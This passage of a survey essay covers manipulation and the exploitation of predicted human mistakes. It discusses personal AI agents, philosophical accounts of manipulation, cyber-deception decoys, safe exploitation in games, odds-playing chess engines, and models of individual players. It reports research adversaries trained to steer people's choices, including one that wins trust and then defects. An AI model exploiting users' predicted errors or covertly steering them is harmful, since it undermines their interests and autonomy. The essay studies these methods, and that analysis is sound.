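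These results are promising, but they probably overstate how well the classifiers work. In five of the ten puzzles, either every player moved the forbidden vehicle or none did. Those five puzzles account for 71 of the 136 games, so a classifier could have scored well partly by identifying the puzzle. The study also did not test whether warnings help, since nobody interrupted the players, and Weerawardhana and colleagues left helping a person recover to future work. Because the classifier detects signs of a coming mistake, an opponent who made money each time the forbidden vehicle moved could use the same predictions.

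Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise warn that even assistive uses can reduce people's autonomy, and ask developers to make sure that people have willingly agreed to be helped.

### Agents that see people's mistakes

Until recently, few operators could watch an ordinary person's plans go wrong from day to day, but personal AI agents have changed that. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, which TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) describes as a competitor to Meta's agent, Muse. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), Dots run continuously and work across whichever apps the user connects. Fortune reported in December 2026 that they can send email and make purchases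 through the user's accounts.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises several uses in which an agent catches the user's oversights. In one, the agent notices that the user's internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal. In another, a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, so the agent checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

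Here the helper hardly needs to worry about Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it can safely assume that almost everybody would like their $300 back. But the shop keeps the $300 if the customer never notices the new price, and the internet company keeps the higher fee. Each company sees only its own dealings with the customer, while the agent may see the receipt, the new price, the email about the policy and that the customer hasn't acted on any of them. This is close to the full view of the maze that SIPS had.

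OpenAI's examples are all of helping. The company also lets users set rules for what their agents may do, and runs a separate check before an agent acts. These controls should make it harder for an agent to spend money or send messages against the user's wishes. They would do less against an operator who, like the key seller, profits by withholding a warning, because the user would have nothing to review.

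## When using someone's predicted mistake is manipulation

The key seller in the maze predicts someone's mistake, keeps quiet about it and charges for the remedy, without lying or making threats. Philosophers would disagree about whether this is manipulation, because they have no agreed account of what makes an influence manipulative.

### Manipulation and its relatives

Seven terms are easy to confuse here. The table applies all of them to the same seller.

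| Term | Definition | What the key seller might do |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Predicting what the target will do next, whatever use the operator makes of the prediction | Work out that the person will get stuck at the second door |
| Exploitation | Choosing an action because it pays the operator if the target errs, at the target's expense | Keep quiet until the person is stuck, then charge for the missing key |
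| Persuasion | Trying to change what the target believes or does, ideally with reasons they can examine | Show the person a map of both doors and argue that a second key is worth the price |
| Manipulation | Influencing the target by bypassing or impairing their reasoning | Start a countdown clock so that the person buys before thinking |
| Deception | Deliberately causing the target to believe something false | Claim that there are no other keys in the maze |
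| Coercion | Removing every acceptable option except one | Lock the person in until they buy a key |
| Nudging | Arranging the options so that people tend to pick one, without forbidding the others | Hang the keys by the entrance, where people notice them |

The definitions of the last five terms broadly follow those adopted for tests at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Under these definitions, persuasion is a broad category that includes manipulation. Rational persuasion means offering facts and reasons, and it works only if these survive the target's scrutiny. Manipulation means deliberately bypassing or weakening the target's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias. Deception is one form of manipulation, but a manipulator can also tell only the truth. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*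 (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real, recent crashes.

Exploitation doesn't require influence. A seller who waits in silence can profit from a person's mistake without changing what the person thinks. Manipulation can also happen without exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a man who uses a manipulative tactic to stop a woman from going back to an abusive partner she has decided to leave.

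### Manipulation as an induced mistake

In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, when someone dwells on a detail that hardly matters to their choice. This account describes Iago's treatment of Othello very well. It fits nagging and peer pressure less well, because the target may have no false beliefs or inappropriate feelings.

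Noggle's 2025 version, the Mistake Account, also counts acting against one's own better judgement as a mistake. Suppose a teenager nags for a new phone until a parent, still convinced that it is a bad idea, buys it. The teenager has induced a mistake of this kind. But the parent might instead have sensibly decided that some peace was worth the money, which would not be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether the account can explain pressure in general.

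Error-aware goal inference mostly finds mistakes the target is already making. The silent seller didn't cause the person to overlook the second door, so on Noggle's account the silence is not manipulation. Using the countdown clock is manipulation, because its purpose is to make the person decide too quickly. Another philosopher, Marcia Baron, still gives us grounds to criticise the silent seller. She regards manipulativeness as a vice of excess, trying too hard or in the wrong ways to influence others. The silent seller has the opposite vice, which also includes withholding useful advice or letting a drunk guest drive home.

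Philosophers also disagree about whose standard determines what counts as a mistake. Some hold that the manipulator must think the target's new belief or reason is bad, while others hold that it must actually be bad. Under the first standard, an operator with an error model will find it hard to claim ignorance, because the program has calculated how likely the target is to be making a mistake.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

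Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An error model is close to a list of such vulnerabilities. Influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can cost people money, but think it does deeper harm to people's autonomy. Someone who doesn't know about an attempt to influence them can't take it into account when they decide, so they lose part of their control over the decision.

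*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still uses this account, defining AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user can't see. The usual objection is that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though they are hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager nagging for a phone hides neither the nagging nor the reason for it. A defender of the account could also say that open pressure is a different wrong, which is consistent but leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by "manipulation".

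It is also unclear what has to be hidden for the influence to count as manipulation. A shopper may know that a company wants to sell them things, and even that it personalises its offers, without knowing that it expects them to forget to cancel a free trial. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or whether a system is involved at all, and that nobody has established which of these matters.

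Exploiting an oversight nearly always requires keeping the prediction secret. If the seller tells the person that they have forgotten the second door, they will remember it and the seller's plan will fail. Other mistakes persist even when the person is told about them. Someone who knows that they never get round to cancelling subscriptions may still not cancel, so an operator can exploit their inertia openly.

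### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues were mainly concerned with AI systems that learn to manipulate people without being designed to. They described four properties that a definition of manipulation might use, and the difficulties with each, but did not settle on one definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by diagramming the causal paths from the system's decisions to its reward. If a path goes through a person's behaviour, the system could get more reward by changing that behaviour. But it may never learn to do so, and a system with no such incentive could still behave manipulatively by chance.

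Intent separates accidents from systematic attempts. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective, which requires no claim about consciousness. They cite a more precise definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in which, roughly, an agent intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected to do at least as well this way as any other. The silent seller kept quiet, could have spoken, and expected to gain more from silence than from a warning, so they meet all three conditions. These conditions are easy to check in a program with an explicit table of payoffs, but much harder to check in a language model, because researchers can't simply look up what it expects or is trying to achieve.

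Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues suggest it is probably necessary for manipulation. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and willingly accept it, and coercion if people know about it but don't accept it. A guilt trip doesn't fit this classification well, since the target may see it and resent it while remaining free to refuse.

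Whether the seller's silence harms the person depends on what would have happened otherwise. On one definition they discuss, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off on balance without it. If the seller had not been in the maze at all, the person would have lost the red gem, so dealing with the silent seller leaves them better off. But if the seller had spoken up, the person could have fetched another key for free, so compared with a warning, the silence costs them the price of a key. Calling the silence exploitation assumes that a warning is the right comparison, which is already a moral judgement about what the seller owed them.

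### Process and outcome

On process accounts, manipulation is wrong because of how it influences people, and on outcome accounts, because of the damage it does. Akbulut and colleagues use both. They hold that manipulation always does process harm, because it undermines the target's ability to deliberate, but does outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting change is bad for the target. They therefore measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how far people's beliefs or behaviour change (efficacy), and found that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy.

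An outcome account, which defines manipulation by its effects, appeals to regulators. The EU's AI Act, for instance, bans manipulative AI only when it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. But if outcomes are the only test, no failed attempt counts as manipulation. An outcome account also can't explain why people object to manipulation that is good for them. Critics of nudging, for example, usually still object when shown that a nudge works.

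Manipulation can leave people more in control of their lives, as when a teacher manipulates a student into taking a course that opens up new careers. A process account has to explain what is wrong with such manipulation. The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further and argues that manipulation usually leaves its targets free to choose, that much of it is benign, and that courtship may even require it. One reply is that false beliefs make people less able to achieve their chosen goals, even if they remain free to choose.

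Accounts that define manipulation by its process also miss some uses of predicted mistakes. A seller who foresees a buyer's mistake and stays silent doesn't interfere with the buyer's reasoning, so only the result gives grounds for complaint. A test for exploitative uses of an error model therefore has to consider outcomes as well as methods.

### Five hard cases

A chess player leaves a pawn undefended, expecting the opponent to take it and lose a rook. The player predicts a mistake, encourages it, hides the intention and profits at the opponent's expense, so nearly every criterion for manipulation applies. Nobody minds, because both players agreed to a game that allows this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats trickery in games as an exception to the usual presumption against manipulation. On that view, the trap isn't wrong at all.

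A magician also relies on predictable errors of attention. The audience has agreed not to know how the trick works, and an explanation would spoil what they paid for. That agreement has limits, so a magician who makes a volunteer's watch disappear still has to return it.

An employer enrols its staff in a pension unless they opt out, expecting that most will never get round to it. Carroll and colleagues discuss the same technique for organ donation, where changing the default greatly increases registrations because of inertia and the effort of switching. Defenders of nudges argue that there has to be some default, so choosing a good one can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people, and uses this to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Some influence may be unavoidable, but whoever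 exerts it is still responsible for what they use it to do. A better defence of the pension is that the employer doesn't profit from the inertia, and that the scheme would probably still work if a letter explained it fully to staff. Neither would be true of a pension company that placed staff in its most expensive fund by default.

A shop near a station puts its umbrellas by the door when it rains. The sales depend on people forgetting their umbrellas, since anyone who remembered one doesn't need another. But the customers already know what they forgot, and although the shop can't correct the mistake, it can sell them a replacement.

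The last case is a navigation app that detects a wrong turn but stays silent because the driver will now pass an advertiser's shop. The key seller stays silent too, but nobody relies on a key seller to point out their mistakes. Drivers rely on the app to tell them when they go wrong, so they reasonably take its silence to mean that they are on the right road. The silence therefore sustains a false belief, and Noggle's account can count it as manipulation.

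### Three questions

These cases suggest three questions to ask about any use of a predicted mistake:

- Would the action still pay the operator if the target did not err?
- Could the operator have corrected the error cheaply?
- Has the target agreed to be played against?

| Case | Still pays without the error? | Cheap to correct? | Target has agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess trap | Depends on the trap | Yes | Yes |
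| Conjuror | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pension default | Employer makes no profit either way | Yes | No |
| Umbrella shop | No | No | No |
| Silent navigation app | No | Yes | No |
| Silent key seller | No | Yes | No |

The combination to look for is no, yes, no, which means the operator is making money from a mistake they could easily have prevented, at the expense of someone who never accepted the risk. Only the app and the key seller fit this combination. Under most of the accounts above, this is also manipulation if the operator caused the mistake or misled the target into continuing with it.

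The question about payoffs is the easiest to check. For example, the key seller profits from staying silent only if the person has made the mistake. But this question can't identify manipulation by itself, because a helper's warning also helps only if the person has made a mistake. The warning isn't manipulation because it corrects the mistake.

### A defender who exploits an attacker's biases

The test gives an awkward result when the target is a criminal. In February 2024, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched ReSCIND (Reimagining Security with Cyberpsychology-Informed Network Defenses). According to ODNI's *IARPA Kicks Off Cybersecurity Research Focused on Attackers’ Psychology* (2024), it aims to use attackers' human limitations, including their decision-making biases. Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, who managed the programme, told CyberScoop that attackers often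 take advantage of human error, "but our defenses don't do that".

Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) report experiments from one of its projects in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*. They asked 61 people who had passed a cybersecurity test to break into a simulated company network and steal data over two days. The network had 38 virtual machines, 13 of them on the path to the data. For 41 participants, the researchers planted false clues that targeted particular biases. One was a note, apparently from an earlier intruder, with login details that offered a quick but risky way forward. It was meant to exploit loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, by making the slower, safer route feel like a loss of time. Other clues were accounts whose names falsely suggested administrator rights. The other 20 participants attacked the same network without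 the false clues.

The researchers also wrote rules for recognising each mistake from the participants' commands, which together form a simple error model. With a false administrator account, for example, the rules counted checking its privileges as rational and trying to use it straight away as biased.

In the second round with false clues, participants aimed 49.5% of their commands at machines on the path, compared with 67.8% in the control group. The clues also led to more intrusion alerts on one important machine. The control group got further into the network, but this difference was barely significant (p = 0.0495), and most participants never got past the second of 12 stages. Two of the clues, including the false administrator accounts, had no clear effect on the behaviour they were meant to change.

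The results suggest that false clues can waste an attacker's time, but not that they do so by exploiting biases. The control network contained no decoys, so a plausible decoy not based on psychological theory might have worked just as well. Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025) have released the participants' keystrokes, notes and hourly questionnaires in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*. These data may help others investigate whether the decoys work by exploiting biases. Two more papers funded by the programme, *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (2025) and *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025), focus on detecting individual biases in attackers.

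Suppose a company plants such clues on its real network. The clues work only if the attacker falls for them, the company could correct the error by labelling them as fake, and the attacker, unlike the participants in the study, has not agreed to any of this. All three answers are the same as for the navigation app. The company even goes further than the app by planting the false information itself, yet few people would say that it wrongs the attacker.

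One response is to accept that the company is manipulating the attacker but deny that this makes its conduct wrong overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On one view, the manipulation is still wrong to some extent, but saving lives outweighs it. On another, the presumption against manipulation doesn't apply to such a target. If the company could protect itself equally well with better locks, it would have a moral reason to choose them on the first view but not on the second.

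Another response is to ask a fourth question, whether the target is trying to do something the operator is entitled to prevent. This gives the intuitive answer about the attacker, but it lets the operator judge the target's goal, often using the same program that predicted the mistake. The program may be wrong about that goal. For example, an employee who opens the planted note could be an intruder's accomplice or could just be looking for a file.

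## Games: beating people by predicting their errors

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a draw scores 0. One player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who notices this can always play paper, which beats rock in half of the rounds, loses to scissors in a quarter and draws in the rest, for an average score of 0.25 a round. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors would average −0.25.

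Paper is the best response here, meaning the strategy that earns the most against a given prediction of what the other player will do. It is also very easy to beat, because if the first player notices the pattern and switches to scissors, an exploiter who keeps playing paper loses every round.

A cautious player can avoid this risk with equilibrium play. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) points out that rock-paper-scissors has only one, in which both players choose at random, with equal chances for each move. Playing this way breaks even on average against any opponent, even an expert who knows the strategy. More generally, in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result, called the value of the game. The drawback is that random play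 in rock-paper-scissors also only breaks even against an opponent who chooses rock too often.

A player can mix the two approaches by playing the best response with probability λ and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) illustrates this with matching pennies, a game similar to rock-paper-scissors but with two moves instead of three. In rock-paper-scissors, the mix works out as follows.

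| Strategy | Average against the player who favours rock | Average against the worst possible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (λ = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed (λ = 0.2) | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| Always paper (λ = 1) | 0.25 | −1 |

Suppose the opponent will either keep favouring rock or switch permanently to scissors. Always playing paper is worthwhile only if the player is more than 80% sure that the old pattern will continue. Mixing paper with random play reduces the possible gain and loss in the same proportion, so the threshold stays at 80%.

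To become that sure, a player needs evidence. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* describes one algorithm that begins with equilibrium play while counting the opponent's moves, and departs from equilibrium only if it finds a clear weakness. Ten rounds are too few to find one, because someone playing at random will choose rock five or more times in about a fifth of ten-round matches. In a hundred rounds, a random player will seldom choose rock more than 43 times, so 50 rocks would be good evidence of a weakness.

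People also switch between the two approaches. Professional poker players study equilibrium strategy but depart from it when they think they have read an opponent, according to Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It*. In *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, Rampal (2020) ran two experiments with turn-based games whose best strategy comes from reasoning backwards from the end. Expert players took advantage of inexperienced opponents who were bad at this, whether Rampal told them about the inexperience or they had to infer it from earlier play. A model of limited foresight fitted the results better than quantal response, game theory's version of the noisily rational model, so human experts also seem to treat their opponents as short-sighted rather than merely careless.

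### Gifts and safe exploitation

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent while still guaranteeing the value of the game on average. Their method relies on "gifts", which are moves that lose something even against an equilibrium player. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts because every move breaks even against random play, which is the equilibrium strategy, so anyone who departs from equilibrium takes a risk.

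Suppose we add a fourth move, leaf, which loses to the other three. The equilibrium strategy is still to choose randomly among rock, paper and scissors, but an opponent who plays leaf now gives away 1. The equilibrium player can hold this 1 in reserve and risk it to exploit the opponent. In the next round they can play paper with certainty, because they can lose at most 1, which the reserve covers. If the opponent plays scissors, the reserve is gone and the player must return to equilibrium. If the opponent plays rock, the reserve grows to 2 and the player can continue exploiting.

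The bank has to record what the player's strategy would win on average against the opponent's move, not what the player actually won. A player who wins three rounds through luck has received no gifts, and if they stake those winnings on a prediction, their average result may fall below the value of the game.

This method also limits the damage from deception. An opponent might play rock too often on purpose to lure the exploiter into playing paper, and then switch to scissors. A player who follows the banking rule can lose only what the opponent has already given away.

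The rule is harder to apply to large games because the player needs to know the equilibrium strategy to tell what counts as a gift. The best programs for no-limit Texas hold'em poker only approximate one. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) extends the idea to players with approximate strategies. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to look for a compromise between safety and exploitation during the game. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual standard of safety is too strict for games of this size, since even a strategy that doesn't try to exploit the opponent will have weaknesses that a clever opponent could find.

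### Chess engines that start without a piece

Computers have been much better than people at chess for about twenty years, so an ordinary match is no longer interesting. Some engines therefore play at odds, starting the game without one or more of their pieces. An engine that starts without a rook should lose against perfect play. It can win only if its opponent makes mistakes, so it does best by steering the game towards positions where mistakes are likely.

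The strongest engines at this are versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Leela's neural network estimates how good a position is and which moves are worth considering. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the developers trained this network further on games at knight odds, in which Leela played without one of its knights against an engine that imitated strong human players, so the network could learn which positions cause such players trouble. In an unofficial match in 2024, the new version played 18 games at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each and 10 extra seconds per move. It won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. The best earlier result was by the engine Komodo Dragon, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 over three matches with grandmasters.

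### Search-contempt

The next improvement changed how the engine looks ahead. Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations over many visits. On each visit, the program follows a path down the tree, favouring moves that have done well so far or that it has hardly tried, then evaluates the position at the end and updates its estimates along the path. It chooses the opponent's replies in the same way, but from the opponent's point of view, so the imagined opponent plays better as the search goes on.

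Assuming that the opponent will find every correct reply is a serious handicap for an engine playing without a queen. Under that assumption all of the engine's moves lose, so the search has little basis for preferring a move that sets a difficult problem. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that ordinary search at queen odds plays better as it examines more positions, up to about 800 per move, and then gets worse.

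Joshi's solution is to stop the imagined opponent from improving. The engine searches its own moves as usual. It also searches the opponent's replies as usual until it has visited a position a fixed number of times. After that, it picks the replies at that position at random, in the proportions in which it had chosen them up to then, even if some turn out to be terrible. The imagined opponent is therefore short-sighted, like the planner in the gem maze, while the engine keeps looking further ahead.

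Suppose the limit is ten visits, and the search has chosen reply A six times, because it looks tempting, and reply B four times. Further search shows that A is a blunder that gives the engine a 90% chance of winning, while B gives it a 10% chance. Ordinary search would shift almost all of its later visits to B and rate the engine's move at about 10%. Search-contempt keeps choosing A 60% of the time, so it rates the move at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%, and is much more likely to play it.

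Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The table shows how often the engine won.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

The two engines differ only in their model of the opponent's replies, so this is close to the experiment that would show how much an error model would help the key seller. At 20,000 positions, that difference more than triples the number of wins. The test used a single fixed opponent, so it can't show how well the method works against people, but Joshi also reports that the Leela bots gained about 150 rating points against human players online after they began using it. On the Elo scale that chess uses, a player with a 150-point advantage should score about 70% of the available points.

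Search-contempt makes the engine play worse moves by ordinary standards. Joshi gives an example from a game that the engine played against itself with a limit of five visits. The engine rejected a move that would have kept the position level and chose one that should lose, because the network wrongly rated the resulting position as about equal. In a normal game, this would be the same gamble as always playing paper in rock-paper-scissors. At rook or queen odds, the engine risks almost nothing because the value of the game is already a loss, so even reckless exploitation is safe in Ganzfried and Sandholm's sense. The risk returns once the opponent has made a mistake and the engine has caught up. The developers have since made the engine search more positions when it is no longer objectively losing.

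### Results against people

On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players faced the Leela bots at a chess club in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the organisers offered prize money for wins and draws, and that playing in person ruled out cheating. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while the engine played at blitz speed, running up to 12 games at once on a home computer. In games it started without a rook, the engine won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166, well above most club players. Its results corresponded to a rating of 2321. Many of the players were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings suggested.

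Every player who won at rook odds scored at least 97% for accuracy, which compares a player's moves with a strong engine's. Some players who scored over 90% still lost. Most of the losses came from complicated tactics that a master could usually have worked out with enough time, rather than from obvious blunders.

The engine performs much better in faster games. In blitz games at the same odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it had won 39 games, drawn 11 and lost 9, which corresponds to a rating of 2909. The gap of almost 600 points between blitz and slow chess is somewhat larger than the usual estimate of about 500 for human play, as we would expect if the engine depends on errors people make when hurried.

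*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize that the Leela Chess Zero project offered in early 2026 to the first strong titled player who could finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games against a bot that gives up its queen in return for a knight. The bot scored more than 86% in the first 300 games, so the organiser allowed players an extra second per move. After several more days and over 400 games at the slower speed, only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, had succeeded. He won by 20 points to 14 after losing on his first day, and said that practising against the queen-odds bots had helped a lot. A target who can play the same exploiter repeatedly may learn to avoid its traps.

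### Why a crude error model was enough

The Leela bots had no information about the individual players they beat. The training opponent imitated strong players in general, and the error model in search-contempt has one main setting, the number of visits before the replies freeze. Some of the bots' built-in assumptions were clearly wrong for many opponents. For example, the bots play as if the opponent is good enough to score 50% at the given odds, so they often accept an early draw from a weaker player whom they would probably have beaten.

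Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, offer a possible explanation for why this works. They studied chess endgames with at most six pieces, for which computers have calculated the correct result of every position. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data included 24.6 million decisions by amateurs playing online and 880,000 from international tournaments.

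A position's "blunder potential" is the proportion of legal moves that are blunders. An increase of 0.2 in blunder potential raised the amateurs' error rate more than a drop of 600 rating points did, which is the difference between a strong club player and a weak one. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. In a few common positions, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones.

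A simple rule fits the data quite well. If β is the blunder potential, then the probability of a blunder is about

β / (c − (c − 1)β)

where c is how many times likelier the player is to choose any particular sound move than any particular blunder. The best fit was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. When half of the legal moves are blunders, the rule gives an error rate of about 6% for amateurs and 1% for tournament players. When 90% are blunders, these rise to about 38% and 8%.

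Skill matters a great deal, but the situation matters more than one might expect. An operator who can choose the situations a target faces can therefore cause many errors without knowing much about the target. The chess engine can do this because it makes every other move. Someone who can only watch and wait for a mistake has more reason to want a model of that particular person.

### Predicting one player's moves

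Maia is a version of Leela that predicts what a person will play instead of looking for the best move. Maia originally came in nine versions, each trained on the games of players of a different strength. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, trained Maia further on the games of 400 players to produce a separate model of each. On average, each model predicted its player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best general version.

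The improvement requires a lot of data. For players with 40,000 recorded games, accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. For those with 5,000 games it rose from 53% to 55%, and for those with 1,000 it fell from 53% to 50%, probably because the model learned accidental features of a small sample. A shop or bank will rarely have records of thousands of comparable decisions by one customer, although a social media company might. Early attempts to model individual grandmasters did not produce the same gains.

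A small difference in prediction accuracy per move is enough to identify people. If a model predicts its own player's moves correctly 55% of the time and other players' moves 50% of the time, then over 3,000 moves it makes 1,650 correct predictions instead of 1,500, while chance would typically change either total by only about 27. McIlroy-Young and colleagues gave their models 100 games by an unnamed player from the group of 400 and picked the model that predicted the moves best. This identified the right player 98.3% of the time. With ten games, accuracy fell to 86%, and much of that success came from players' habitual openings. When the researchers ignored the first 30 moves of the ten games (counting each side's moves separately), accuracy was only 11%, compared with 0.25% for random guessing.

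When McIlroy-Young and colleagues used only blunders, accuracy rose slightly, to 98.9%. A person's mistakes therefore seem at least as distinctive as their good moves. The researchers warn that methods like this could expose people trying to stay anonymous.

More recent models predict people better by using more of the context. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) trained a small model on 117 million online games and gave it the position, the last 20 moves and the time left on the clock. It predicted the exact move 55.2% of the time, compared with a reported 53.3% for Maia 2, a newer general version of Maia, on its developers' own test data. The person's move was among Otter's top five predictions 91% of the time. Without the history and the clock, accuracy fell to 47.6%. The history contributed more, but the clock helped at every skill level. Training took 30 days on one fairly old graphics processor.

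Otter systematically underpredicts blunders, which Kumar S describes as a limitation of all such models. Serious mistakes are rare, so they have little influence on training, and the model tends to predict a sensible move even where the player blunders. Such a model could still help an exploiter, who is mainly interested in the mistakes, because the blunder doesn't need to be the most likely move. If a model gives the correct move a 70% probability and spreads the other 30% over several blunders, that 30% may be all the exploiter needs to decide whether a trap is worth setting. This depends on whether the probabilities are accurate, which the percentage of exactly predicted moves is not enough to establish.

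### Training an adversary on a model of people

Chess engines exploit people while following rules those people know. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (*PNAS*, 2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan developed a general method for steering people's choices in simpler tasks. They first trained a small neural network to predict what people do in an ordinary version of the task. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, on this network, rewarding it whenever it pushed the network's choices in the desired direction. Training it on people would have taken far too long. Finally, they tested the adversary on new volunteers.

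In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face, worth one cent, if their choice paid off. The adversary decided in advance which squares would pay on each turn. It was meant to make people prefer a target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so neither was better overall. The researchers trained the network on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on another 157. The second group chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

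The adversary achieved this mostly through timing. Every reward was real, but people saw a misleading sample of them. The adversary rewarded the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to notice. In simulations, some modelled players tended to return to the target square after trying the other one without success. The adversary then assigned a reward to the other square just after they had left it.

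Another task tested self-control. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and do nothing when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it received no information about how the person was doing. The 139 people who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors, about 23% more than the 9.5 made by people who saw the symbols in random order. The adversary placed more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but spread them out enough that people didn't become alert.

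The last task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it. The researchers tripled the investment and passed it to the adversary, which decided how much to repay. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to make as much money as possible and another to make the two sides' total earnings as equal as possible. The selfish adversary made large repayments early on to gain the person's trust, then cut them sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than either the fair adversary or a player that repaid random amounts. The fair adversary also built trust early on, but used it to encourage investments large enough to let it even out the earnings. It left a significantly smaller gap between the two sides' earnings than the selfish adversary or the random player did.

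The two adversaries learned from the same model of human investors and differed only in their rewards. This is good evidence that changing the objective can take little work, at least in a small game where the program already controls the money. Of the three tasks, only this game tested exploitation directly, since an operator would have gained nothing from people's choices in the other two. The stakes were a few cents, and steering people between two identical-looking squares is probably easier than changing a decision they care about.

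People also differ in how easily an adversary can steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted smaller, more interpretable networks to the tasks with the squares and the symbols. They found that a measure of people's behaviour before any manipulation predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60. The roughly 36% of people who resisted the manipulation had shown little preference for either option beforehand. An operator with records of people's ordinary behaviour could use a measure like this to choose targets.

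### When the opponent model is wrong

Dezfouli and colleagues also tested, in simulation, how well an adversary works against a learner it wasn't trained on. They trained one adversary on a standard learning algorithm and another on the network that imitated people, then swapped them. Against the human-like network, the adversary trained on it got 76.4% of choices for the target square, while the other got only 58.1%. The adversary trained on the human-like network got 55.2% against the standard algorithm. Both mismatched adversaries still did slightly better than 50%, but they lost most of their influence.

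A wrong model of an opponent can also be worse than no model. Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, studied this in a simple war game with two planning methods that can use an opponent model to predict how a plan will turn out. One was Monte Carlo tree search. The other was a rolling horizon evolutionary algorithm, which starts with a complete plan of several actions, changes it at random and keeps the changes that help.

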